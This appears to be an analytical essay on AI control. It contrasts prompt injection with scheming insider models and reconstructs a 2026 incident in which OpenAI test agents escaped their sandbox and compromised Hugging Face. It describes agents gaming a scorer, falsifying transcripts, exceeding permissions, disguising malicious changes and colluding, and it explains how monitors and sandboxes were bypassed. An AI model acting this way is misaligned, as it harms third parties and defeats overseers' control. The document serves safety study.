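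If the landlord's assistant worked that way, the stranger's message would have been harmless, because the stranger had no right to the tax return and so couldn't have passed on that right. But the compiler received each file name separately, from a known source, whereas a language model receives everything in one sequence of text. When the model proposes to send a file, the surrounding software usually can't tell whether the landlord or the stranger prompted it.

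Butler Lampson had started from a more suspicious position in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data, without having to trust the program, and still prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. One answer is to cut the program off from everything except the customer, but most useful programs need other services. The customer then has to control every channel through which information might leave, including channels not designed for communication. Lampson noted that even the bill for using the program could carry a little information about the data.

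Hardy's tokens wouldn't solve the customer's problem, because Lampson's program isn't confused about whose authority it is using. It has a legitimate right to read the data and is designed to leak them. That makes it a much better model of a scheming agent, though in some ways still too mild. Unlike an ordinary program of 1973, a schemer could learn about the defences and adapt to them. It could also do harm without leaking anything. Even if a company confined a coding agent perfectly, the agent could deliberately return faulty code through the one channel the company has to keep open to receive the work, so somebody would still have to check it.

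### Security from outsiders and from insiders

Companies already trust valuable things to employees who might betray them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) borrows its definition of an insider from personnel security. An insider is a person who has legitimate access and exploits it, or intends to, in ways that could cause harm. The paper argues that the definition works just as well if "entity" replaces "person". RUSI, a British defence think tank, adds in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* that some methods for managing human insiders also apply to AI systems. In *Control & Computer Security*, a public conversation with Shlegeris, the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly describes the main methods for human insiders as rigorous vetting, continuous monitoring and plans for when something goes wrong.

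Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks AI companies haven't absorbed this. His essay *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* contrasts the fixed limits a company places on its users with the code reviews and second signatures it uses on its engineers. A customer who rents a computer from Amazon can run any program on it and still shouldn't be able to open another customer's files. That rule holds without anyone watching, so it works for millions of customers. Measures against insiders depend on colleagues' time and attention. They are practical because there are far fewer engineers than users, and because an engineer caught attacking the company usually loses their job and may go to prison.

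The line between the two isn't sharp, as Shlegeris says. Security staff investigate odd events to try to catch outsiders who have got in, and companies build administrative tools that let engineers do routine work through a short list of safe actions. The attackers' methods can overlap too. At Binance, outsiders did their damage by taking over insiders' computers. A commenter on the essay, dan smith 2, argues that outsiders who steal an employee's credentials are the most damaging kind, which is why many security teams assume that someone has already broken in.

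Shlegeris says the security staff he talks to at AI companies often seem to picture their future AI engineers as outsiders, working through small, carefully locked-down systems. He expects these AIs instead to have an employee's access and to outnumber their reviewers, so he thinks AI combines the hard parts of both problems. He adds that defenders would also have many advantages, and that research on AI control would be hopeless without them.

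The two adversaries differ in other ways too.

| | A stranger using prompt injection | A scheming model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hostile aim | A person, by way of text that the agent reads | The model itself, as training left it |
| Access | Whatever the hijacked agent can reach while the planted text has an effect | Everything its job requires, every day |
| Knowledge of the defences | Guesswork, trial and error, and published research | Potentially detailed, especially if it helps to write or run them |
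| Number of attempts | Many, at little cost | Few, if people withdraw the model once they catch it |
| Patience | Lasts until someone fixes the flaw or the money runs out | Could behave well for months |
| Coordination | Has to find accomplices or hijack several agents | Copies may share an aim without having to agree on it |
| The model as a defender | Generally on the owner's side | May only pretend to help |

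The number of attempts favours the defender against a schemer, and the effect can be large. Suppose that one planted message in a hundred works and that a stranger can send 500 of them without any consequences. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

Now suppose that a scheming model also succeeds in one attempt in a hundred, but that the company catches it in half of all attempts and withdraws it the first time. In the remaining 49 per cent of cases nothing happens and the model can try again. The chance that it succeeds before the company catches it is

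0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 0.02.

(These figures are also invented.) This result might not hold if the model waits for an attempt with a much better chance than one in a hundred, rather than making attempts at random, or if the company isn't willing to withdraw it. Another commenter on Shlegeris's essay compares a team of 100 human developers with a team of 100 agents. A company that fires one bad developer loses about one per cent of its staff. The agents are all copies of one model, so whatever the company does about one copy's behaviour affects all 100. Catching one copy reveals something about all the others, which isn't true of human staff. But withdrawing the model could stop most of the company's work, and restarting only the offending copy would give the model another attempt.

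Using copies of one model also makes collusion easier, which weakens a protection that companies hardly notice they have. A commenter observes that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to rob their client because their interests differ, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. Many two-signature rules rely on this difference in interests. If one copy of a model writes code and another approves it, the approval may add very little protection.

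### Whether agents need an employee's access

The most substantial reply to Shlegeris is that companies can keep permissions narrow. One commenter sketches how this might work for software. Some agents could read parts of the code and propose changes in a test environment, others could review the proposals, and a third group could guard sensitive data and release it only for a good reason. The commenter doubts this arrangement would last, because a single agent that does the whole job would be cheaper, easier to build and probably better at it.

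Someone else answers that this temptation isn't new. Human developers would also deliver features faster with full control of the live systems, and most software companies still don't give it to them. Restrictions may even be more workable for agents than for people. As dan smith 2 points out, a person would resign if they had to repeat one step a thousand times and ask permission each time, but an agent could do that without much delay. An agent can also read the documentation for a new task almost instantly, so it doesn't need standing access to everything to understand its work. The risk of losing colleagues' respect over a mistake also tends to make people careful. Agents don't face that risk and act much faster, so dan smith 2 concludes that they shouldn't get an insider's privileges at all.

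A commenter who has worked as a systems administrator describes how large companies already divide power among insiders. The administrators who run most of the systems may have no access to the logs of their own actions, and a separate team decides who can use what. For AI, the commenter would add a boundary between the machines that run the model and the tools it uses. An agent has no need to touch the hardware it runs on, so any sign that it had done so would deserve investigation.

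These replies show that Shlegeris's guess about access needn't come true, but not that narrow permissions will suit the work companies most want from agents, which is long research and engineering projects whose steps nobody can list in advance. One commenter thinks the disagreement may depend on whether short-lived agents, each with a small task and no memory of the previous one, can do most valuable work. If they can, narrow permissions look practical. Using short-lived agents would also make it harder for a schemer to carry a plan from one day to the next, though not impossible, because an aim that training had built into the model would be present in every new copy. If valuable work needs agents with long memories and broad responsibilities, companies will face commercial pressure to give them an employee's access.

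Another commenter says companies now restrict access mostly because a junior developer could wreck a database with one mistaken command. Even when set correctly, permissions designed to prevent such mistakes would probably be inadequate against a strong and misaligned AI.

hmartyb rejects the comparison with employees altogether. On this view, AI is one more form of automation, like a script, and a human administrator can control it like any other tool. The worst security failures are social, and an agent won't plug in a memory stick that it found in a car park. Unlike a person's loyalty, hmartyb adds, an AI system's alignment "can be explicitly enforced".

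Much of that is reasonable for a hijacked assistant, which is rather like a tool in the wrong hands. But as an answer to the fear of scheming, it assumes the point in dispute. Developers can enforce a model's permissions but can't enforce what it is trying to achieve, and calling it a tool doesn't change that. The argument about permissions is the stronger reply because it would still work if hmartyb were wrong about the model.

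### Which defences need an honest model

Suppose the developer of the landlord's assistant has added five defences. The developer has trained the model to ignore instructions in incoming mail. A separate filter scans each message before the model reads it. The assistant can open only this year's folder and can send attachments only to people in the landlord's address book. The landlord has to approve every attachment. The system plans each task from her own request, before any model reads the mail.

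In one version of the story, a stranger's message asks for a user's tax return from last year. In the other, the model tries to leak her financial records without any stranger's involvement, to serve a goal it has hidden from its developers.

Training the model to ignore planted text helps a great deal against an adversary outside the model by lowering the attack success rate, although Freestone notes that on one widely used test, defences that lowered it also made agents noticeably less useful. The training does nothing against an adversary inside the model, because there is no planted text to ignore. It depends entirely on the model's willingness to do as its developers ask, and a scheming model only appears willing.

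The filter is a separate program, so it doesn't depend on the model being honest. It still fails in the second version because it checks incoming mail, and the landlord's mail that morning contains nothing malicious. If the developer made the filter check what the assistant was about to send instead, it would have some chance of catching both thefts.

Permissions work the same way in both versions. The assistant can't open the folder containing last year's return, whether a stranger or the model itself is behind the attempt. Restricting recipients to the address book also blocks both thefts, unless the intended recipient is already in it. A scheming model can wait longer for such a recipient to appear than a stranger can.

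Limits of this sort can have holes, as the disclosures about office assistants show. Claude Cowork already blocked most outgoing traffic when PromptArmor tested it, and the researchers still got files out. They were playing an outsider, but a hostile model inside Cowork could have used the same gap, because it was in the limit itself. A prompt injection case can therefore reveal a good deal about the routes out of a system, which both adversaries have to use.

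The landlord's approval falls somewhere in between. She would probably refuse a request to send her tax return to a stranger. But a scheming model could make the request when it would look routine, and if the model also writes the explanation she reads, she is still relying on its honesty. The developer can reduce that dependence by having ordinary software show her the actual file and recipient. The approval also has to come before any data leaves. Breached.company reports that in the January cases, data could be gone before users had a chance to intervene.

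The last defence is a newer kind of design, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL. One model sees only the owner's request and writes a plan. Another reads the untrusted mail but can't use any tools, so it can't carry out instructions planted there. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. This is close to Hardy's remedy, and CaMeL's name refers to capabilities. In the first version of the story, the system makes its plan before reading the stranger's message, so the message can't change the plan.

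In the second version, the planner itself may be the schemer. The design would still help, because the software would enforce its rules about where tax returns can go, whoever wrote the plan. The protection against a hostile planner would come from those rules, which amount to permissions. The separation between the two models, which makes the design so effective against prompt injection, would add very little.

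A popular rule of thumb has a similar flaw. Willison calls an agent dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders could have written and a way of sending information out. Breached.company recommends a rule built on this, under which an agent may have any two of the three in one session, but needs human approval or separate sessions to have all of them. The rule makes sense against strangers, because removing the outside text stops them from giving the agent orders, and removing either of the others leaves them with nothing to steal or no way to collect it. But a scheming model doesn't need orders. It can leak private data if it has access to the data and a way to send it out, and the rule permits that pair. A company that also wanted protection from its own model would have to restrict the pair even when no outsider could have written anything the agent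 reads.

Freestone's distinction between kinds of defence is nearly right. He counts instructions to the model and filters on its output as settings, and only rules enforced between the agent and the data as security, because those rules still hold when someone has manipulated the model. An auditor who asks how a company kept an agent away from medical records won't accept an instruction to the agent as sufficient protection.

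Freestone is less convincing on two details. He dismisses human approval along with the settings, but his evidence is a Kiteworks survey of 225 organisations in which 41 to 44 per cent hadn't introduced basic controls such as human oversight, and 55 to 63 per cent lacked measures such as a switch to stop their agents or a way to isolate them from the network. Many companies apparently don't apply these safeguards, but we can't tell from the survey how well they work for companies that do. Freestone also says that an agent should inherit its user's permissions and never exceed them, but the landlord's assistant needs narrower permissions than she has. It could follow his rule and still send off her tax return, since she is allowed to read it and email it to anyone.

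### Agents that sway other agents

The two adversaries can also appear together. A scheming agent might hijack agents that are not themselves hostile by writing text that they read and obey. The July agents at OpenAI exchanged messages through a shared board and sometimes accepted goals from one another without good reason, though nobody has shown that any of them was scheming.

In such a case, some of the work on prompt injection becomes useful against an insider again. The other agents have no hidden aim, so a developer can train them to be wary of instructions from their peers and to report suspicious ones. This helps only if the developer has thought of peers as a possible source of planted text. A company that filters mail from strangers may well not check messages between its own agents, because they come from inside. Hardy's principle applies here too. An agent that passes on a request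 should be able to pass on only the authority it has, so that an approval from an agent with no right to approve anything would have no effect, however confidently it was worded.

This protection disappears if the agents are copies of the schemer, because they may share its aim and need no persuading. Using different models for different jobs makes that less likely, and makes an approached agent more likely to refuse or raise the alarm. But it doesn't stop an agent from persuading employees. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay asks whether companies should isolate AI workers from human insiders, since an agent with no access to a sensitive system may still be able to talk to someone who has it. The UK test in which an agent put pressure on a software maintainer suggests that this is a realistic concern. The maintainer refused, but an employee who had worked happily with the same agent for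 a year might find it harder to say no.

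## Whether the safeguards failed or were missing in the Hugging Face intrusion

At the time of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had a sandbox and a security-monitoring tool, but it did not apply most of the protections that its customers get. Agents had first got around their isolation two months earlier.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI meant its sandboxes to keep agents apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through a shared internal service that had internet access. On 12 May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note in that service asking whether any other agent had it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that found such notes began leaving their own, and the service became an unplanned message board.

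On 26 May agents used the service to reach the internet. The same day, agents in an unrelated run, where OpenAI did allow some web access, found Hugging Face users' exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July intrusion, but its agents were evidently using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

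An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but training continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that training of a new, highly persistent research model began on 11 June. That model learned its habits while the message board was available, and it later did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator powers over the shared service while taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The next day, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI discloses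 this alert in its technical report but not in the blog post summarising the report.

OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of its employees' reasoning. An alert about hacking may have seemed unremarkable during a test of hacking. If so, the same confusion could arise in any test of this kind, because the assigned work and the misconduct trigger similar alerts.

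The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. When cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July, this information still hadn't reached the people who most needed it.

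### The intrusion and its discovery

The repairs delayed the agents only briefly. In the records that Wijk and colleagues studied, the first agents started work at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI dates the next unauthorised internet access to 00:06 on 8 July. Agents also set up new message boards that day. By 10 July they had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed in a public dataset.

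OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small minority of all the agents, but of the 533 that were active on the board around the time the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. That suggests that the failure to keep agents apart, which let hundreds of them use one agent's discovery within hours, mattered as much as the failure to keep them off the internet.

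Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run commands on one of its production systems, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the live platform. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

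As far as the published accounts show, no safeguard at OpenAI ended the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a detection system that uses language models to sort through security signals. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company describing how it had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new paths. The path that worked was hard to find among the thousands that failed. The agents made little effort to hide from people, so they hadn't planned this concealment, but a hostile model could use the same method deliberately.

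One safeguard hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to run an openly available model on its own machines instead.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had already gone to the local police. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

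At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud credential store and took full control of one of the machines their sandbox ran on. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had kept and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack on its systems. The companies compared notes and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

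In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate for the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, which the company treats in its later technical report as separate from the actions that led to the Hugging Face compromise. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI connected its agents to that attack nine days after it began, with Hugging Face's help.

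### What was running

The sandbox is the clearest case of a safeguard that was in place and failed. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws in the shared service. Anthropic's tests, by contrast, had internet access by mistake.

OpenAI emphasises that these flaws were new, which is a good defence of the service's maintainers but a weaker defence of the design. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that letting every isolated agent reach one component with network access was a classic failure of isolation. Horatau points out that browser designers assume an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox, so they build further barriers and monitoring behind it. OpenAI couldn't have repaired flaws it didn't know about, but it could have designed the system so that flaws in one service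 didn't open a path to the internet.

OpenAI also had reason to doubt the design by July, because agents had been using the service to get out since May. After the outage, OpenAI closed the routes it had found, but agents found a new one within hours. Closing routes one at a time is a poor defence when thousands of agents are looking for new ones.

The intrusion is evidence about whether safeguards work, as well as whether companies apply them. A sandbox of this design at OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, failed against the models of July 2026. The failure is weaker evidence about stricter sandboxes, which OpenAI wasn't using for these tests.

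Some barriers stopped the agents for a while. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had already escaped part of its sandbox, and the agent then went through the shared service. OpenAI does not mention any alert triggered by these blocked attempts, or any agent being removed from the test because of one. An agent lost only time when it was blocked, so it could keep guessing, much as an attacker using prompt injection can.

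The monitoring tool, by contrast, raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and people decided to let the run continue. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI broadly accepts this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

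Treating that decision as a purely human error would overstate how well the safeguards worked, because people are part of them. An alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The tool that raised the alarm on 27 June may have worked well, but the tool, the staff and their instructions together didn't stop the agents.

### What was off

OpenAI's customers get several protections that the test agents didn't have. Classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests or answers, block many cybersecurity tasks. Standing instructions, called a system prompt, direct the model to stay within set limits. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, also has a review mode in which a second model checks risky actions before Codex carries them out.

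As a further internal safeguard, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers. These monitors covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI confirms that they didn't run on the tests in this incident.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) observed in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that, with the usual restraints gone, containment depended on the sandbox. The security tool could flag unusual network activity, but nothing checked what the agents intended or whether an action fell outside their task.

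OpenAI had a good reason to leave off the classifiers. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and a classifier that blocks hacking would make the measurement meaningless. In its July announcement, OpenAI gave this reason for leaving off its deployment safeguards in general. But the reason doesn't justify leaving off a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, because such a monitor wouldn't change the score. OpenAI later explained the missing monitoring by saying it had focused on monitoring everyday coding work and paid less attention to research runs.

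The gap in monitoring was a choice at least as much as an oversight, if a New York Times report from September is right. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the report's opening. Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the workers said that no additional security protocols followed. The newspaper saw the messages, but the workers are anonymous, and which kind of monitoring they wanted is unclear from the passage.

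### What the missing safeguards might have done

After the incident, OpenAI tested several of the missing safeguards on recordings of what the agents had done or in new experiments. OpenAI's most important conclusion is that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

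OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the production system prompt and harness could cut that rate to less than one per cent of its baseline. (OpenAI calls the harness the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another.) When OpenAI ran its review model on recordings of the incident, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested.

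These claims are plausible. The agents wrote openly about breaking into other companies' systems, and some noted that they had no permission to do so. A program reading their reasoning should detect statements like these. Wijk and colleagues also think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of its safeguards. No outside investigator has therefore checked OpenAI's figures, and the company has an interest in showing that it already had a solution.

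Hindsight is a particular problem for the claim about the monitor. For its retrospective review, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at finding that type of behaviour. It doesn't make clear whether the system behind the "more than a day" claim includes those improvements. If it does, the monitor was tested on the same incident that was used to improve it. Either way, the claim is about the system OpenAI had in August, so it doesn't show what would have happened if staff had switched on the monitor they had on 7 July.

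OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate either. A monitor that flagged every run would catch every intrusion, but staff would soon learn to ignore it. With tens of thousands of agents in one batch of tests, a false alarm in one run in a thousand would page staff dozens of times. The Hugging Face agents were probably conspicuous enough for a fairly strict monitor to flag. But without the false-alarm rate, nobody outside the company can judge how much attention staff would have given the alert about them.

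The timing also leaves some doubt about whom the monitor would have protected. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted Hugging Face's internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours later. A page that came "more than a day" before the breach could have arrived at any time in the first two days or so. By the end of that period the agents had already broken into the application on Modal and taken over accounts elsewhere, so the page might have come in time to protect Hugging Face but not those earlier targets.

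Someone would also have had to act on the page. OpenAI's staff received warnings in late May and on 27 June, but the activity continued after both. The outage on 4 July led to a pause, but only until 7 July. A page about agents' reasoning would have been easier to interpret than an alert about network traffic, because it could have included an agent's own words about planning to attack a real company. Staff would probably have made a better decision with that information, but the record doesn't establish that they would have.

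The July agents were also unusually easy for the monitor to catch, because they tried to disguise their actions but made very little effort to disguise their reasoning. A scheming model that knew about the monitor would have a motive to keep its plans out of its chain of thought. OpenAI's replay therefore supports using such monitors against agents that aren't trying to evade them, but provides almost no evidence about how well they work against agents that are.

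The accuracy of the records is slightly in dispute. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These were obvious, small-scale tests, and the monitors may read a more reliable record than the transcripts. But monitoring depends on accurate records, so OpenAI should explain the difference.

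OpenAI also doesn't publish the baseline for the reduction to under one per cent, so we can't convert it into a number of break-ins. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 or so agents in the attack, about seven would have remained. Those seven might have achieved nothing without the others' help. But when agents can share discoveries, the number of attackers is a poor guide to how much damage they can do. In this attack, a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's data, and the others copied it.

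OpenAI also doesn't name the model it used in this experiment. It had cut off access to the research model that drove the intrusion, and it told the outside investigators that even its own researchers couldn't use that model. The result may therefore describe GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about five per cent of the agents in the attack, or some other model. A system prompt is also only a request, which a cooperative model will follow but a scheming one could use as a guide to looking trustworthy.

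The review model doesn't depend on the agents' goodwill, because ordinary software can refuse to carry out any action the reviewer rejects. But a replay shows only which of the recorded actions the reviewer would have flagged, not what an agent would have tried next. These agents had looked for workarounds when they met refusals before. A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions but lets the agent try again after each one might only delay it. The same reviewer would be a much stronger safeguard if a single flagged action ended the run.

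### Whether a safeguard that was off counts against control

Even if OpenAI is right about all of this, a critic can reply that a safeguard doesn't protect anyone when it is left off. OpenAI had a good monitor elsewhere in the company, but it did not help Hugging Face's staff, who spent a weekend under attack. If control depends on precautions that companies predictably skip, its success in experiments gives little reason to expect it to work in practice.

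A defender of control can answer that this criticism is about whether people apply the safeguards, not how well the safeguards work once applied. Similarly, a crash in which the driver wasn't wearing a seat belt doesn't show that seat belts are useless.

The defender is right about the monitor and the review model, but the critic's point applies beyond one summer's carelessness. Developers have to remove some safeguards to find out how dangerous a model can be, and they do this with their newest models, before anyone knows how those models behave. Unless they plan otherwise, they will tend to run the riskiest tests with the fewest protections. An estimate of how often companies apply safeguards should therefore weight these tests heavily. A company that monitors 95 per cent of its agents could still be badly exposed if the other five per cent are its strongest models taking hacking tests.

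Some safeguards are compatible with the test, which partly solves that problem. Besides the monitor, OpenAI could have used a reviewer that allowed attacks only on the practice target.

The defender's answer that safeguards were off doesn't apply to the sandbox, which was in use and broke. Someone who thinks the incident was a failure of containment can still argue that a better sandbox would have held, and OpenAI's new design is based on the same assumption. But that is a prediction about a safeguard that didn't exist in July, and the fact that other safeguards were off isn't evidence for it.

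### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut the research sandboxes off from the shared service. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model that drove the intrusion. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

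The new sandboxes address Horatau's criticism fairly directly. High-risk agents now work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so breaching one agent's sandbox or a supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also plans to follow its own advice about testing defences with AI agents. It plans to set off an alert whenever an agent tries to get round the barriers, so even failed attempts would have a consequence if somebody responds.

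OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For its Astra models, which it thinks may have critical cyber capabilities, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI is also changing its training rewards to encourage agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. This training should make incidents like July's less common, but a scheming model could learn to repeat these lessons without accepting them.

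The most important change may be the rule for staff who receive an alert. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. The two limits add up to an hour, much less than the five and a half hours between the first alert and the first attempt to stop the tests on 19 July, or the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face.

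The rule depends on someone being available. The alert on 27 June came on a Saturday, and those on 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. Hugging Face was also under attack over a weekend, and has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI now pages staff around the clock and is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

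## Whether models that cheat or overreach predict models that scheme

OpenAI designed most of its fixes around agents like those in July. Whether those agents' behaviour helps predict what a model with hidden long-term aims would do depends on what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and colleagues could study this in unusual detail because OpenAI gave them the agents' unedited chains of thought, in which the agents wrote freely about cheating.

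### What the July agents wanted

Some of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, because the flaw the agent has to use doesn't give an attacker what the task requires. Soon after setting up their main message board, the agents worked out the answers the test expected, including those for impossible tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the flaw to get its answer. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would give them clues.

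Hundreds of agents broke into another company, largely to learn how to beat a check that OpenAI wasn't running. An agent could have got full marks by handing in the answer it already had.

The investigators used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Each agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in credentials or infrastructure that the group could share, and 21 in helping peers. When the classifier picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

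In a sample of transcripts, the investigators found no agent that mistook the attack for an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents did hold back. One saw another uploading malicious material to Hugging Face, called it malicious and took no part. A second kept using stolen credentials but decided against shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third, which had gained access to an email account, asked the group whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email went by the same name as the one that found the first way into Hugging Face's data, so it apparently objected to emailing a stranger but not to breaking into a company.

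None of the agents told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead. This gives developers little reason to expect that well-behaved copies of a model will report badly behaved ones.

In every case the investigators saw, agents that altered records said they did it to fool the scorer. Agents rarely reasoned about how to escape human notice, and that reasoning was weak. The clearest examples were the harmless-sounding descriptions they attached to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face, which would have misled anyone there who read them. The agents sometimes deceived people, but only as a minor part of getting through a test.

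These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described a disguised submission without making clear that the disguise was deceptive. The investigators never caught it lying but aren't confident that they would have. Any such bias would probably make the agents look more innocent than they were.

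### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of these agents did things that a model wanting only a high score for itself would not have done. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn more about the scorer. Other agents recruited them and pressured those that were reluctant. One agent that still had a very large budget considered ending its run early for the team's sake, and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another arranged for information to reach the group after its own run had ended, and noted that it would never see the result.

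This blurs the contrast between score-seeking and scheming. An agent that works for others' success after its own run has finished seems to care about what happens after the current episode, as Carlsmith's schemers do. Its concern was modest, though, since the others only wanted to pass the same test. Several of the volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose by helping.

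OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the agents cooperated because this habit spread to channels that nobody had provided. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they shouldn't have shared, rose sharply.

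If OpenAI is right, the agents in July colluded without sharing a hidden aim, helping one another out of a working habit that they applied too broadly. That is still a problem for any safeguard that assumes one copy of a model won't help another when it has nothing to gain.

### Impossible tasks and rewarded cheating

The two accounts of what happened in July differ on what the agents were looking for. According to OpenAI, they were cheating by searching online for solutions, which Hugging Face seemed likely to have. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how to trick the scorer mattered more. They concede that the motives are hard to separate, because the record of an earlier attempt could serve either purpose. But only their account explains why agents that already had the answers kept going.

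The distinction affects how far the behaviour might spread. A student who learns how to deceive examiners can do it again in every subject, while stolen answers help with only one exam. An interest in fooling the scorer is therefore the more worrying motive, even though both kinds of agent only wanted to pass.

OpenAI could also examine how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the scope of the other investigation. Impossible tasks played a large part. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests. Those tasks make up 22 per cent of the test, but they account for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

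(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

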